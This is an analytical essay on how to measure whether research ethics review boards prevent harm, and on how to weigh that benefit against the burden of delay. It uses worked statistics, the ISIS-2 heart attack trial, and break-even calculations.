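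A second argument is that review deters misconduct before a board reads a protocol. Coleman and Bouësseau expect this deterrence to help weed out the most egregious misconduct. A researcher who plans to skip consent would have to either admit it to a committee or lie in writing. The argument is persuasive because even a mediocre committee would probably object to a plan to withhold penicillin from people with syphilis.

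Deterrence works less well on people who are willing to break the rules. Coleman and Bouësseau describe a lawsuit over a trial of a meningitis drug in Nigeria, which alleged that children in the control group received inadequate medication, that nobody told their parents effective treatment was available nearby, and that someone had forged the documents showing ethics approval. If the allegations were true, requiring approval did not protect the children in that trial. Deterrence therefore depends on somebody checking, and OHRP inspects less than 1% of the boards it oversees in a year.

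If most of the protection comes from having to submit a plan at all, a quick and inexpensive review might deter nearly as much misconduct as a slow one. Deterrence is a good reason to have review, but it doesn't justify the number of forms, meetings or revisions in the present system.

To justify closer scrutiny, boards would have to reduce risks that researchers have overlooked in good faith. There is some evidence on whether they try. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* cites a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 boards at 10 large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent document in 88% of the reviews. Among reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, 21% did not address ways to minimize that risk, and half of all reviews included no comparison of risks and benefits.

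Those omissions are worrying, because a board must make a finding on both points before it approves a study. But members may have settled those points before the meeting, and a well-designed protocol may leave little to discuss. In the same data, about four-fifths of the reviews of riskier studies did address how to reduce the risk. So boards plausibly prevent some injuries, though the researchers might have thought of the same reductions themselves.

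The third argument is that ethics review, like a parachute, may be so obviously useful that demanding a trial of it is silly. According to an old joke in medicine, no proper trial has ever shown that parachutes save lives, yet nobody would volunteer for the group that jumps without one. Lynch, Nicholls and colleagues (2019), in *Of Parachutes and Participant Protection*, see several reasons to believe that boards protect people, but also important reasons to question it.

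The comparison with parachutes has limits. People trust parachutes without a trial because those who fall from a plane without one almost always die. The benefit is immediate and large, and nothing else could explain it. Nobody knows how many participants would be injured without ethics review, but most studies would probably injure nobody. Any harm may take years to appear, and a sponsor or doctor may prevent it even without review. Unlike parachutes, review can also delay treatments that other people are waiting for.

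The parachute argument works for the most extreme proposals. Nobody needs a trial to know that stopping a plan to infect people secretly would prevent harm. The argument doesn't work for most of what boards do, such as rewording a consent form or choosing between two acceptable ways to monitor a drug's side effects, where the benefit could be small, zero or negative. It also doesn't help institutions with the decisions they usually face, such as whether to add another committee, exempt another category of research or send a study back for another revision. They rarely have to decide whether to abolish review.

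The lack of evidence also doesn't show that review does nothing, though critics sometimes treat it as if it did. Researchers haven't run the large, careful comparisons needed to support that conclusion, and a small comparison could easily miss a large benefit. If review prevented two-thirds of serious injuries, as in the earlier example, a comparison of 500 reviewed studies with 500 unreviewed ones would find, on average, 0.5 injuries in the first group and 1.5 in the second. With numbers this small, there would be a 38% chance that the reviewed group had at least as many injuries as the other, which would make review seem useless.

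## How could prevented harm be measured?

### Why counting injuries fails

The number of injuries in the studies a board approves is not a reliable guide to the quality of its review because injuries depend too much on luck, as Luke Gelinas argued at the October 2024 webinar held by OHRP and FDA.

Whether anyone is injured in a single trial is weak evidence of how carefully a board reviewed it. Suppose that serious injuries affect 1 in 1,000 participants in trials approved by careful boards and 2 in 1,000 in trials approved by careless ones. In a trial with 100 participants, the chance of at least one such injury is then about 10% after careful review and 18% after careless review. An evaluator who initially thinks either kind of board is equally likely to have approved the trial should put the chance of a careless board at 47% if nobody is injured and 66% if someone is.

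Combining many trials helps, but the numbers required are enormous. Suppose review cuts serious harm from 1 in 1,000 participants to 1 in 2,000. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need roughly:

7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0005 × 0.9995) / (0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000 people

That makes 94,000 people in total. For scale, GAO cites an FDA report that just over 38,000 people took part in the trials supporting 50 new therapies. The formula also treats participants as independent, but people in the same trial share the same dose and the same mistakes, so the comparison would need even more people.

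A short clean record does not show that a new review body's incident rate is low. By the statistical rule of three, if there have been no incidents in *n* projects, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 200 projects without an incident, the true rate could be up to about 1.5%, or an average of three incidents per 200 projects. The body would need a clean record of 3,000 projects to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, and this assumes that someone would have noticed any incident.

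Evaluators can instead count a more common problem that leads to harm, such as dosing errors. If review halves a problem that affects 5% of participants, about 900 people per group are enough to detect the change. The problem must also be a good predictor of injury. Most of the methods below similarly measure something easier to observe than prevented harm, so the evaluator has to argue that the two are connected.

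### Test proposals with known flaws

An evaluator submits a test proposal containing a known flaw to see whether the board finds it. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes an early example from 1982, in which Goldman and Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major universities with medical colleges. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form.

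Twenty-two boards took part. They objected to the consent forms fairly consistently but differed on what was wrong with them, and a substantial number approved the flawed designs. Those boards wouldn't necessarily have let the studies go ahead, since they could still have held them up over the consent forms. The chair of one board later disputed that judging scientific design was part of a board's job. An evaluator and a board therefore need to agree in advance on what counts as a flaw.

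GAO tested three independent review boards without their knowledge. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), a testimony to Congress, describes how investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical license, and a device to help women heal after surgery, then sent the boards a protocol for the device. The device matched several of FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk.

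One of the three boards approved the study unanimously, after asking for a consent form written at a fifth-grade reading level. Its minutes described the device as "probably very safe". The board had accepted a false claim that FDA had already cleared the device, though it could have checked this in FDA's online database. The second board asked for the results of the animal tests mentioned in the protocol. A member of the third board called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

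The test showed that a board could approve a dangerous study, but it didn't measure how often boards do so. GAO chose three boards with light paperwork requirements. Erica Heath, who ran another review company, called them "the low-hanging fruit of the industry" in Applied Clinical Trials' *IRB Found Coasting Through*. Even in a random sample, one approval out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

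GAO's test also combined two skills, detecting fraud and recognizing danger. None of the three boards questioned the forged license, but two saw that the study was dangerous. A board that is bad at detecting fraud can still protect people from honest mistakes, which are probably far more common.

Undercover tests can also damage trust. Daniel Dueber, the chief executive of Coast IRB, which had approved the device, complained in BioWorld that it was hard to understand why anyone would submit a fraudulent trial. Coast changed its policy on checking applicants' credentials but later closed. Jon Newlin, who directs operations for a research protection program in New York, suggested to Relias Media a gentler version in which a few people at the institution would know about the test and the institution would use the results only to improve its own reviews.

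A good test would start with real protocols that researchers have agreed to lend. Experts would add one flaw to some of the protocols, rate how serious each flaw is, and leave the others unaltered to measure false alarms. Someone in the review office would know which protocols were tests, so that none of the studies could start. Two scorers would then check whether the review board's letter identified the flaw and required a change that would fix it.

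Suppose the board finds 24 of 30 planted flaws. Its detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 90%. This is good evidence that the board finds more than half of such flaws, but not that it outperforms a board that found 20. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either way would take around 250 flaws. A board with an 80% overall rate could also miss most of the serious flaws. If 20 of the 30 flaws were minor and the board found all of those, it found only 4 of the 10 serious ones.

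To estimate prevented harm from a detection rate, an evaluator also needs to know how many real proposals have such flaws, how much harm the flaws would cause, and whether anyone else would have caught them. The evaluator could check the last of these by sending the same test proposals to the sponsor's reviewers and the hospital pharmacy. A harder problem is that experts can only plant flaws they have thought of, and the most dangerous flaw in a new kind of research may be one nobody has considered.

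### Duplicate review by independent panels

Duplicate review means giving the same real proposal to two panels that don't know about each other. The best model comes from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which has twice sent about 10% of its submissions to two committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

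In the second, larger experiment, two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*). Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%. This gives a kappa of about 0.35, not much better than the 0.29 for the three English ethics committees. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time.

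The committees agreed even less about ethics. One set of committees flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only 3 papers were flagged by both. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't random, but whether a paper was flagged depended mostly on which set of committees reviewed it. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute this to reviewers being unsure what to flag.

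Researchers can also use duplicate review to estimate how many flaws both panels missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Suppose independent experts confirm that Panel A found 12 real flaws and Panel B found 10, with 8 in common. Panel A found 8 of Panel B's 10, so its detection rate is about 80%, and the total number of flaws is about 12 / 0.8 = 15. Together the panels found 14, so they probably missed one. Unlike test proposals, this method uses flaws that occur in real research. But the estimate will be too low if the panels have similar training and tend to overlook the same flaws.

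Panels can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence compared reviewers' scores with how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Scores correlated with citations for rejected papers but not for accepted ones, which suggests that the reviewers were better at recognizing weak papers than outstanding ones. A research board could similarly have members rate each study's risk at approval, then check whether the studies they rated riskiest had more problems.

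Some disagreement between boards comes from precedent. Laura Stark, a historian and sociologist who has studied boards at work, said at the OHRP and FDA webinar that boards often follow their own precedents for similar studies. Two boards can therefore disagree even when each is consistent with its own past decisions. Rosenfeld suggests using consistency as an internal measure and requiring boards to justify any departure from precedent.

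NeurIPS generally accepted a paper if either committee did, so the experiment didn't put authors at a disadvantage. The exceptions were four papers that one committee had accepted but that turned out to have a fatal flaw. An experiment with two safety panels should normally do the reverse and apply any important protection that either panel requires. This protects participants but adds to the burden on researchers.

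Estimating disagreement from existing reviews would be cheaper, but it may make a system look more consistent than it is. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) tested one such estimate against the 2021 experiment. The version that assumed four reviewers per paper predicted 21.9% disagreement, while the actual rate was 26.6%, excluding papers that their authors withdrew.

Another cheap option is to re-review only proposals that boards have approved. In the 1990s, the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments had two reviewers rate the documents for each of 125 approved and funded studies. According to the National Academies, 14% received one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale of ethical concern, and all of those posed more than minimal risk. This suggests boards were missing serious problems. However, two-thirds of the sample involved radiation, so the 14% rate may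 not apply to research in general.

### Checking what happens after approval

A required change protects nobody unless researchers carry it out. *Should IRBs Monitor Research More Strictly* describes an early debate in which the ethicist Arthur Caplan argued that boards spent too much time on "paper promises" and almost none on making sure researchers kept them. Post-approval monitoring is meant to make sure that researchers do what they promised.

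Inspections used for measurement should cover a random sample of studies, because inspections prompted by complaints will make research look worse than it is. *Consent and discontent* describes a Scottish project that randomly selected 12.5% of the studies a board had approved in the previous year. A board could sample high-risk studies more heavily, as long as it corrects for this when calculating overall rates.

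Inspectors should check whether researchers carried out each protective change and whether it ever made a difference. Suppose a board required weekly kidney tests in a drug trial with 200 participants. Records show that the team did nearly all the tests, and that abnormal results led doctors to stop the drug for five people. A board can't identify the people it protected much more precisely than this. Some of the five might have recovered anyway, or their doctors might have ordered the tests without the board's requirement, so five probably overestimates how many people the requirement protected.

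Monitoring can also prevent some of the failures that an evaluator would want to count. Penn State's program offers research teams guidance before they enroll anyone so that they can fix problems early, which is probably good for participants. Rachel Lally, who oversees the university's research compliance, thought that monitoring could probably help measure effectiveness but that doing it well took resources. SACHRP adds that even when researchers behave properly, it is hard to tell whether the board is the reason.

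### Asking participants

Surveys can reveal harms that medical records leave out, such as pressure to stay in a study or a careless breach of privacy. The Research Participant Perception Survey, developed by Rhonda Kost and colleagues at Rockefeller University, covers participants' experience from consent onward and includes a question about whether the information they received beforehand prepared them for what happened.

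Gelinas doubts that participants can tell whether the board or the research team was at fault for a bad experience. The board approves the consent process, but the team explains the study and answers questions. If a participant didn't know about a painful procedure, the board may have approved an incomplete form, or a nurse may have rushed through a complete one. He thinks surveys could still work if they focus on what the board controls. An evaluator could ask participants what surprised them, then check whether the approved form had mentioned it.

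High satisfaction is weak evidence of protection, because patients can be content with a study even after receiving misleading information about it. The radiation committee also surveyed almost 1,900 heart and cancer patients, many of whom had joined a study or been invited to join one. Most of that group felt free to decline or leave, but the committee's reviewers found consent forms that suggested patients might benefit from experimental drugs when this was highly unlikely.

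The opinions of researchers and board members are even less useful. In a large study from the 1970s by Bradford Gray and colleagues, at least 96% of each group thought review had protected people's rights and welfare to some extent. But according to the National Academies, when Gray's team compared consent forms before and after boards changed them, they found no significant difference in average readability or completeness.

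### Observing and scoring deliberation

Boards could also be judged by how well they discuss a proposal. Stark observed three boards and interviewed their members and a national sample of board chairs. She calls the justifications members give for their opinions "warrants". A member might cite clinical experience, knowledge of the neighborhood or time spent caring for a sick relative, and the board's decision may depend on which of these the other members take seriously.

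An evaluator could score a board's discussions by having two people independently read transcripts or attend meetings. They would record whether the board identified the most serious risk, discussed how likely it was, considered ways to reduce it and compared the remaining risk with the study's benefits. Lidz and colleagues recorded some of these things, and their results appear in *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*. Rosenfeld would also check whether the same few people dominate every meeting.

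A good discussion can still end in a bad decision, and a short one may only mean that the proposal was simple. Board members may also talk more carefully when an observer is present. The discussion scores would be more convincing if, across 60 test proposals with planted flaws, members found many more of the flaws in high-scoring discussions. If they didn't, the evaluator may only be measuring how articulate the members are.

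### Estimating the harm that each change averted

The methods so far don't estimate how much harm a board prevented. Experts could do so by judging what would have happened without each change the board required. Lisa Lee, who oversees research integrity at Virginia Tech, described a simpler version to Relias Media. An evaluator would look for the risks in recently approved studies and check how the board had asked researchers to reduce them. If a questionnaire included questions about suicidal thoughts, for example, the board should have made sure a trained professional was available to help.

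A fuller version would begin with the changes coded as risk reductions. For each one, experts would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm from the proposal with and without the change. They shouldn't know which version came first or who suggested the change. Because the safer version is often easy to spot, the evaluator should mix in changes that researchers made on their own and changes that made a study more dangerous.

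The calculation for one kind of harm is:

harm averted = participants × (risk without the change − risk with it) × chance that nobody else would have made the change

Suppose a board lowers the dose in a trial with 100 participants. Experts' median estimate is that 3% would have suffered kidney damage at the original dose and 1% will at the lower one. They think there was a 50% chance that the sponsor or pharmacist would have lowered the dose anyway. The board therefore averted an estimated 100 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 case. If the experts' estimates of the original risk ranged from 1.5% to 9%, the estimate would range from 0.25 to 4 cases, and the evaluator should publish that range.

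Harms of different severity should be counted separately at first. Ten mild rashes and one death are both harms, but adding them together requires a value judgment that medical experts aren't especially qualified to make. A board's changes that increase risk should count as negative, or the total will include its successes but not its mistakes.

This method's biggest weakness is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. An expert who says 1% when the true risk is 0.1% will overstate the benefit tenfold. Evaluators can test for this by asking the same experts to predict injury rates in completed trials whose results they haven't seen, and can then give less weight to those who do badly. This won't help much with harms that have never happened. The method also leaves out deterrence, because a dangerous proposal that is never submitted has no required changes to assess.

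Despite these problems, this is probably the best method available to a single board. The evaluator has to state what would have happened without review, and others can challenge each estimate.

### Designs with a real comparison

When similar studies receive different amounts of review, evaluators can compare how much harm occurred instead of imagining what review prevented. A rule change can create such a difference. For example, GAO notes that the revised Common Rule exempted more types of research from board review. An evaluator could compare harm in those types of research before and after the change, using similar studies that still needed review to account for other trends.

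Suppose privacy complaints rose from 4 to 6 per 1,000 participants in the newly exempt studies, and from 4 to 5 in the studies that still needed review. The estimated effect of the exemption would be one extra complaint per 1,000 participants. But an institution may stop collecting reports on a study once it is exempt, and complaints would then appear to fall, so the evaluator needs data that doesn't depend on the board. Researchers may also redesign studies to qualify for the exemption, which would change the mix of studies in each group.

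Staggered introduction gives the evaluator more control. A university adding a new kind of review to 12 departments could introduce it in three randomly chosen departments each quarter. Until the last group starts, it could compare departments that have the new review with those still waiting every quarter. Every department would have the review within a year, which makes this approach easier to accept. The design requires data from before the first department starts, and the comparison will miss harms that take five years to appear. Researchers might also rush to submit risky projects before their department's start date.

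Random assignment is the clearest way to measure prevented harm, and Resnik called for it in *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness*. A practical version would take low-risk proposals that could lawfully receive either lighter or fuller review and randomly assign each to one. Assigning researchers rather than individual proposals would be better, because someone who gets detailed comments on one study may apply them to the next.

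The evaluator would then compare participants' understanding, complaints, privacy breaches and departures from the protocol, along with the time and money spent. Suppose 5% of low-risk studies have a significant problem, and the institution would adopt lighter review if it could rule out a rise to 8%. The comparison would need about 830 studies in each group, or somewhat more if researchers rather than individual studies were assigned to the groups, so several institutions would probably have to take part.

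Even a well-run trial would only measure the difference between two levels of review for one kind of study. Rosenfeld points out that measuring the effect of removing a single board's decisions would greatly understate the effect of the whole system, because the research would still take place in a profession shaped by ethics review. Researchers assigned to lighter review might write careful consent forms because earlier boards taught them to. A finding of no difference would be a good reason to use lighter review for such studies, but not to abolish review.

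### Is it ethical to randomize review?

There is a strong case for randomly assigning low-risk studies to different levels of review. Nobody knows whether fuller review protects people better in these studies, and the same study can already receive different levels of review at different hospitals, as PARITY did. Random assignment would turn some of that variation into evidence about whether fuller review helps.

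The NeurIPS experiment is a partial precedent. An IRB approved it after finding that it posed no more risk to participants than the normal review process. But it mainly affected authors and reviewers, and its rules gave duplicated papers a second chance. In a trial of ethics review, any harm would fall on research participants, who may never have heard of the trial and might reasonably expect the usual protection.

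Several safeguards would reduce this concern. The trial should compare only levels of review that the institution could already lawfully use. An experienced reviewer should screen every proposal first and remove any with a serious risk. An independent committee should watch the results and stop the trial if the group with lighter review does clearly worse. Consent forms should describe the review accurately, so that nobody joins a study wrongly believing that a full board examined it.

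It would be wrong to withhold review from dangerous studies to measure the resulting harm. Evaluators can instead give every high-risk proposal the ordinary review and send a random half to a second panel as well. This would show whether the second panel prevents problems, and no one would lose any protection. It wouldn't show how much the first review achieves, but institutions more often need to decide whether to add a review than whether to eliminate review altogether.

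### Ranking the methods

This ranking is based on how directly each method bears on prevented harm, assuming that the evaluator carries it out well:

| Rank | Method | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random assignment | Usually covers only low-risk studies or extra layers of review |
| 2 | Staggered introduction | Late harms, and few departments to compare |
| 3 | Rule changes | The groups may differ in other ways |
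| 4 | Expert estimates of averted harm | Depends on judgments about events that didn't happen |
| 5 | Post-approval monitoring | Others might have added the same safeguard |
| 6 | Test proposals | Unknown how many real proposals have such flaws |
| 7 | Duplicate review | Both panels may be wrong |
| 8 | Participant surveys | Hard to separate the board's effect from the research team's |
| 9 | Scoring deliberation | A good discussion may not make a study safer |

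A method's rank can change with how an evaluator uses it. Participant surveys alone provide little evidence of prevented harm, but they measure outcomes well in a randomized trial. Test proposals rank sixth, but a board could run them within months and get results it can act on.

For rare disasters, the first three methods are much less useful, because no feasible comparison would include enough disasters. An evaluator would have to rely mainly on test proposals and expert estimates, and accept a much less certain answer.

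## How can burden be weighed against harm prevented?

Burden is measured in days and dollars, and protective benefit in injuries prevented, so weighing them requires a common unit. Critics of review have often used lives as that unit. They count the patients who die while a board delays research that would have saved them, and ask whether the board protects as many participants.

### What delay cost in one heart attack trial

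In 2011 Simon Whitney, a physician and lawyer, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published a formula for the number of people who die because ethics review delays a successful trial. Hunter, who rejects their conclusion, calls it the most sophisticated version of the argument. The formula is:

deaths from delay = eligible patients per month × fall in death rate × months of delay × rise in use

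The first term in the formula is the number of people each month who could benefit from the treatment. The second is the difference, in percentage points, that the treatment makes to their chance of dying. The third is how much later the results arrive because of review. The fourth is the share of eligible patients who get the treatment once the results are known, minus the share who were already getting it. Doctors take years to adopt a new treatment, but this can be left out of the formula. If results arrive eight months late, doctors reach every stage of adoption eight months late, so the total loss equals eight months of benefit at the final level of use.

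Whitney and Schneider applied the formula to ISIS-2, the trial of aspirin and streptokinase in which American hospitals enrolled so few patients. They started from 760,000 US hospital admissions for heart attack in 1987 and took 31% of those patients to be eligible, which gives 19,633 a month. They put the fall in the death rate at 5.6 percentage points and the delay at 8 months. Use of clot-dissolving drugs rose from about 1% of patients to 76%, a rise of 75 points. With those figures:

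19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75 ≈ 6,597 deaths

Whitney and Schneider reported 6,538. The gap is almost certainly due to rounding, because a fall of 5.55 points gives 6,538 exactly and rounds to 5.6.

The 5.55 is slightly too high. In the trial's main report, *Randomised trial of intravenous streptokinase, oral aspirin, both, or neither* (1988), 13.2% of patients who got neither drug died of vascular causes within five weeks, compared with 8.0% of those who got both, a difference of 5.2 percentage points. Whitney and Schneider seem to have taken 42% of 13.2%, but 42% was the reduction in the odds of death (deaths divided by survivors), which is always larger than the percentage reduction in the death rate. Correcting this lowers the estimate to about 6,100.

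The length of the delay matters much more. The 17,200 patients joined at about 510 a month worldwide. If the United States had enrolled as many patients as Britain, the trial would have finished about 8 months sooner, and if it had enrolled as many per head of population, about 20 months sooner. Rory Collins, one of the trial's leaders, had earlier assumed a delay of only 6 months.

| Delay | Why this figure | Deaths, 5.6-point fall | Deaths, 5.2-point fall |
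|---|---|---|---|
| 77 days | Average review time in New South Wales, 2012 | 2,100 | 1,900 |
| 6 months | Collins's assumption | 4,900 | 4,600 |
| 8 months | US matches Britain's enrollment | 6,600 | 6,100 |
| 20 months | US matches Britain's enrollment per head | 16,500 | 15,300 |

Hunter presents the 77-day result of 2,087 deaths as what the method would imply in "the Australian context", but he kept the American patient numbers. Australia has about a fourteenth of the US population, so the Australian figure would be closer to 150.

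All these estimates assume that no other trial would have changed doctors' minds in the meantime, so they are too high if one would have. They also leave out patients in other countries, which makes them too low.

Christie, Gabriel and Dear made a simpler calculation for Australia in *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*. They surveyed the 15 centers in one cancer trial and found that ethics committees took 70 days on average to give a final reply. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by roughly 1% a year, or 360 lives. A two-month delay is a sixth of a year, so they attributed a sixth of the 360, or 60 deaths a year, to ethics review.

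This estimate attributes the whole improvement in survival to trials that Australian committees had delayed. Some of it surely came from earlier diagnosis or less smoking, and much of the rest from research abroad. If trials produced half the improvement, and a fifth of that depended on Australian centers, the 60 deaths would become 6. The estimate is useful mainly for its reasoning that delaying every trial by two months leaves patients permanently two months behind the care they could have had.

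### How much of the estimate survives Hunter's reply?

Hunter replies that ISIS-2 was slow in the United States because patients had to give detailed written consent, and he argues that researchers ought to get informed consent whether or not a regulation requires it. On this view, the months were lost to treating patients properly, and would still be lost if there were no review boards.

Hunter's objection holds for consent itself, but not for a four-page consent form. British doctors could just mention to patients that they would be taking part in research. Patients were probably owed more than that, but someone having a heart attack can't make much use of a long form. If a short, honest explanation had raised US enrollment to half of Britain's, the trial would have finished about 4.4 months sooner, and the unnecessary part of the form would account for about 3,400 deaths instead of 6,100.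 Nobody knows whether half is the right fraction, so the objection reduces the estimate by an unknown amount but doesn't eliminate it.

He also objects that most trials find nothing that saves lives, so delaying them causes no deaths. The 6,000 deaths therefore can't be multiplied by the number of delayed trials. Whitney and Schneider agreed that ISIS-2 was unusual, since few trials find a large benefit for such a common condition. If a board delays 100 trials by a month each, and one of them would save as many lives as ISIS-2, the delays cause an average of about 8 deaths per trial. The board can't tell in advance which trial that will be, so the average still matters. A trial with a disappointing result can also save lives if it shows that a treatment already in use is harmful.

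Hunter thinks his most important point is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research stays about the same. This is a good reply to the claim that a two-month wait destroys two months of research. A scientist who submits her next protocol while running her current study may lose almost nothing. The reply is weaker when a trial is ready to start and the wait delays its results, because patients who needed that treatment gain little from progress on something else.

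Hunter's argument doesn't apply to ISIS-2, where the delay came from slow enrollment, so staff had to run the trial for longer and had less time for other work. There is also some evidence against the general claim. Most of the centers that Christie and colleagues surveyed said the effort of ethics submissions limited their participation in other trials. The centers had an interest in saying so, and a submission took only 12 hours on average, but Hunter offers no data to the contrary.

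The method is still sound, but its one large example is uncertain. Delaying research kills people whom the research would have saved, and the formula can be used to estimate roughly how many. To estimate the deaths caused by a whole review system, researchers would have to apply the formula to a random sample of trials, including failed ones, and count only the delay that a better process would have avoided. Hunter himself accepts that avoidable delay may cause some deaths, and wants to end repeated reviews by several committees as soon as possible.

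### Deaths on both sides

Whitney's book *From Oversight to Overkill* (2023) extends the argument to the whole US system. According to one summary of the book, the stricter oversight since the late 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. A larger figure that circulates with the book, 10,000 to 100,000 American deaths a year, is a reviewer's low-confidence guess.

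Both sides of this comparison are estimates. The estimate that review prevents few deaths is based on how few deaths from research are known. Whitney could find five people who had died unexpectedly from research in the previous 25 years. But those five died despite review, so we can't infer from them how many deaths review prevented.

A better argument is that such deaths don't seem to have been more common before oversight tightened. If true, this would suggest that the tightening achieved little, though not that review itself achieves little. But there are too few deaths to show even that. If stricter oversight had halved the expected number of deaths from four a decade to two, there would still be a 27% chance of at least as many deaths in the decade after as in the decade before.

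A before-and-after comparison also needs the right dates. *AstralCodexTen IRB history error* corrects a review of the book that had treated two waves of enforcement as one. The first wave began in 1998, after a critical report from the inspector general. The review attributed the crackdown to the death of a volunteer in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins, but that death came in 2001, so it counts as a death under strict oversight.

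The estimate of tens of thousands of lives lost to delay depends heavily on ISIS-2 and a few other striking cases. Whitney may still be right that delay causes more deaths than review prevents, because the benefit of a single lifesaving trial can outweigh many injuries. But the ratio of thousands to one compares a generous estimate of deaths from delay with a count of something other than the deaths review prevents.

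### A case where economists estimated both sides

The FDA's user-fee program, which set target dates for drug reviews, is a rare case where economists quantified both speed and safety. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) used data on drug sales, review times and market withdrawals to estimate that faster review was worth $14 billion to $31 billion. The estimated gain was $7 billion to $11 billion for drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for consumers.

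To estimate the harm, they deliberately made worst-case assumptions, blaming the program for every drug submitted under it and later withdrawn for safety reasons, and assuming that those drugs had helped nobody. Even then, the loss was about 56,000 life-years. In another account of the work, Philipson and Sun put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion and the loss at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Dahlmann, in *The value of lives lost and extended*, gives the life-years behind that loss as 55,600, which implies a value of about $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year.

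Philipson and colleagues also express the gain as 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, which they calculated by dividing the $14 billion to $31 billion by $100,000 per life-year. That range therefore includes the drug companies' profits. Consumers' gains alone come to 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, which still exceeds the worst-case loss. If a life-year is valued at $300,000, however, consumers' gains fall to between 23,000 and 67,000 life-years, and the program might have done more harm than good.

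The economists couldn't measure how much harm the program had caused, so they asked whether it would still be worthwhile under the largest harm they could plausibly assume. This method is more useful here than the result. Their worst case isn't quite the worst possible, because it leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on the market. But its assumption about withdrawn drugs was so pessimistic that the program probably did more good than harm.

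Review boards can borrow the idea of working backward from the decision, but they can't copy the whole calculation. Research proposals have no equivalent of drug sales, which give some idea of what people think a drug is worth. Nobody announces the injuries that a board prevented, whereas a dangerous drug may be publicly withdrawn from the market.

### The break-even point

The break-even point is the amount of harm that review must prevent for its benefit to equal its cost. It is useful when the cost is roughly known and the benefit isn't, which describes most boards. Call the total yearly burden *C*, the number of proposals *N*, and the average loss from a serious incident *H*. If review prevents *p* incidents per proposal, the yearly benefit is *N* × *p* × *H*. Setting this equal to *C* gives:

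*p* = *C* / (*N* × *H*)

A hypothetical board reviews 400 proposals a year at a total cost of $8 million, or $20,000 each. If a serious incident would cost $200 million, the board must prevent 8 / 200 = 0.04 incidents a year to break even, which is one every 25 years, or one per 10,000 proposals.

The $8 million has to include the whole burden. Suppose it consists of $1 million for the review office, $2 million of researchers' time, and $5 million for delay and abandoned research. An administrator who counted only the office's budget would think preventing one incident in 200 years was enough to justify review.

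The answer changes in proportion to each input:

| Yearly burden | Loss per incident | Must prevent one incident every | Proposals per prevented incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $200 million | 25 years | 10,000 |
| $4 million | $200 million | 50 years | 20,000 |
| $16 million | $200 million | 12.5 years | 5,000 |
| $8 million | $2 billion | 250 years | 100,000 |
| $8 million | $20 million | 2.5 years | 1,000 |
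| $8 million | $1 million | 6.5 weeks | 50 |

The last row is close to the case of a board that mostly prevents moderate injuries, which would need to prevent eight a year. For deaths, the life-year values from the drug study give a rough guide. At $100,000 to $300,000 per life-year, an $8 million board must save between 27 and 80 life-years annually. If a typical participant who died would otherwise have lived another 40 years, the board must prevent between two deaths every three years and two deaths every year.

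The break-even rate counts only incidents that review prevents, so the rate of incidents without review must be higher unless the board would stop them all. If the board stops 40% of the incidents that would otherwise occur, research without review would have to produce one per 4,000 proposals, or one every ten years at this institution, for the board to break even. A board that stops none cannot break even, however severe the incidents are. Test proposals and expert estimates of averted harm can help estimate the percentage a board stops.

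The average loss can also mislead. Suppose nine incidents in ten cost $10 million and the tenth costs $1.91 billion. The average is still $200 million, but almost all of it comes from the rare disaster. If the board is good at catching ordinary mistakes but misses the disastrous ones, each incident it prevents saves only $10 million. To break even, it would then have to prevent four incidents every five years instead of one every 25 years.

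Burden can also be concentrated in a few proposals. Suppose one of the 400 proposals has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being another ISIS-2, and review delays it by a month. The expected toll of that delay is about 0.77 deaths. If each of those patients would have lived another ten years, and a year of life is valued at $100,000, the delay costs about $770,000, or nearly 40 times the board's average cost per proposal. A board could therefore greatly reduce its burden by identifying the few proposals where delay would do the most harm and reading them first.

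A board can break even overall while most of its work is wasted. Suppose that 40 of the 400 proposals are risky, and that review prevents one incident per 1,000 risky proposals and none among the rest. The board then prevents 0.04 incidents a year, exactly enough to justify its $8 million cost, but it spends $7.2 million on proposals where it prevents nothing. A quick check to identify the risky 40 would keep nearly all the benefit for a fraction of the cost, provided the check was reliable and researchers couldn't avoid full review by describing their work as safe.

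The board can't confirm from its own record that it has passed the break-even point, since even without review an incident might be decades away. But the calculation makes the question easier for experts. Few people could say how many incidents review prevents per proposal, but experts may be able to say whether it is more than one in 10,000. If their estimates range from one in 500 to one in 5,000, they differ by a factor of ten but all support the board. If the estimates range from one in 2,000 to one in 100,000, the calculation doesn't settle the matter, and it makes sense to reduce the burden of review or collect better evidence.

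### Can consent be traded for speed?

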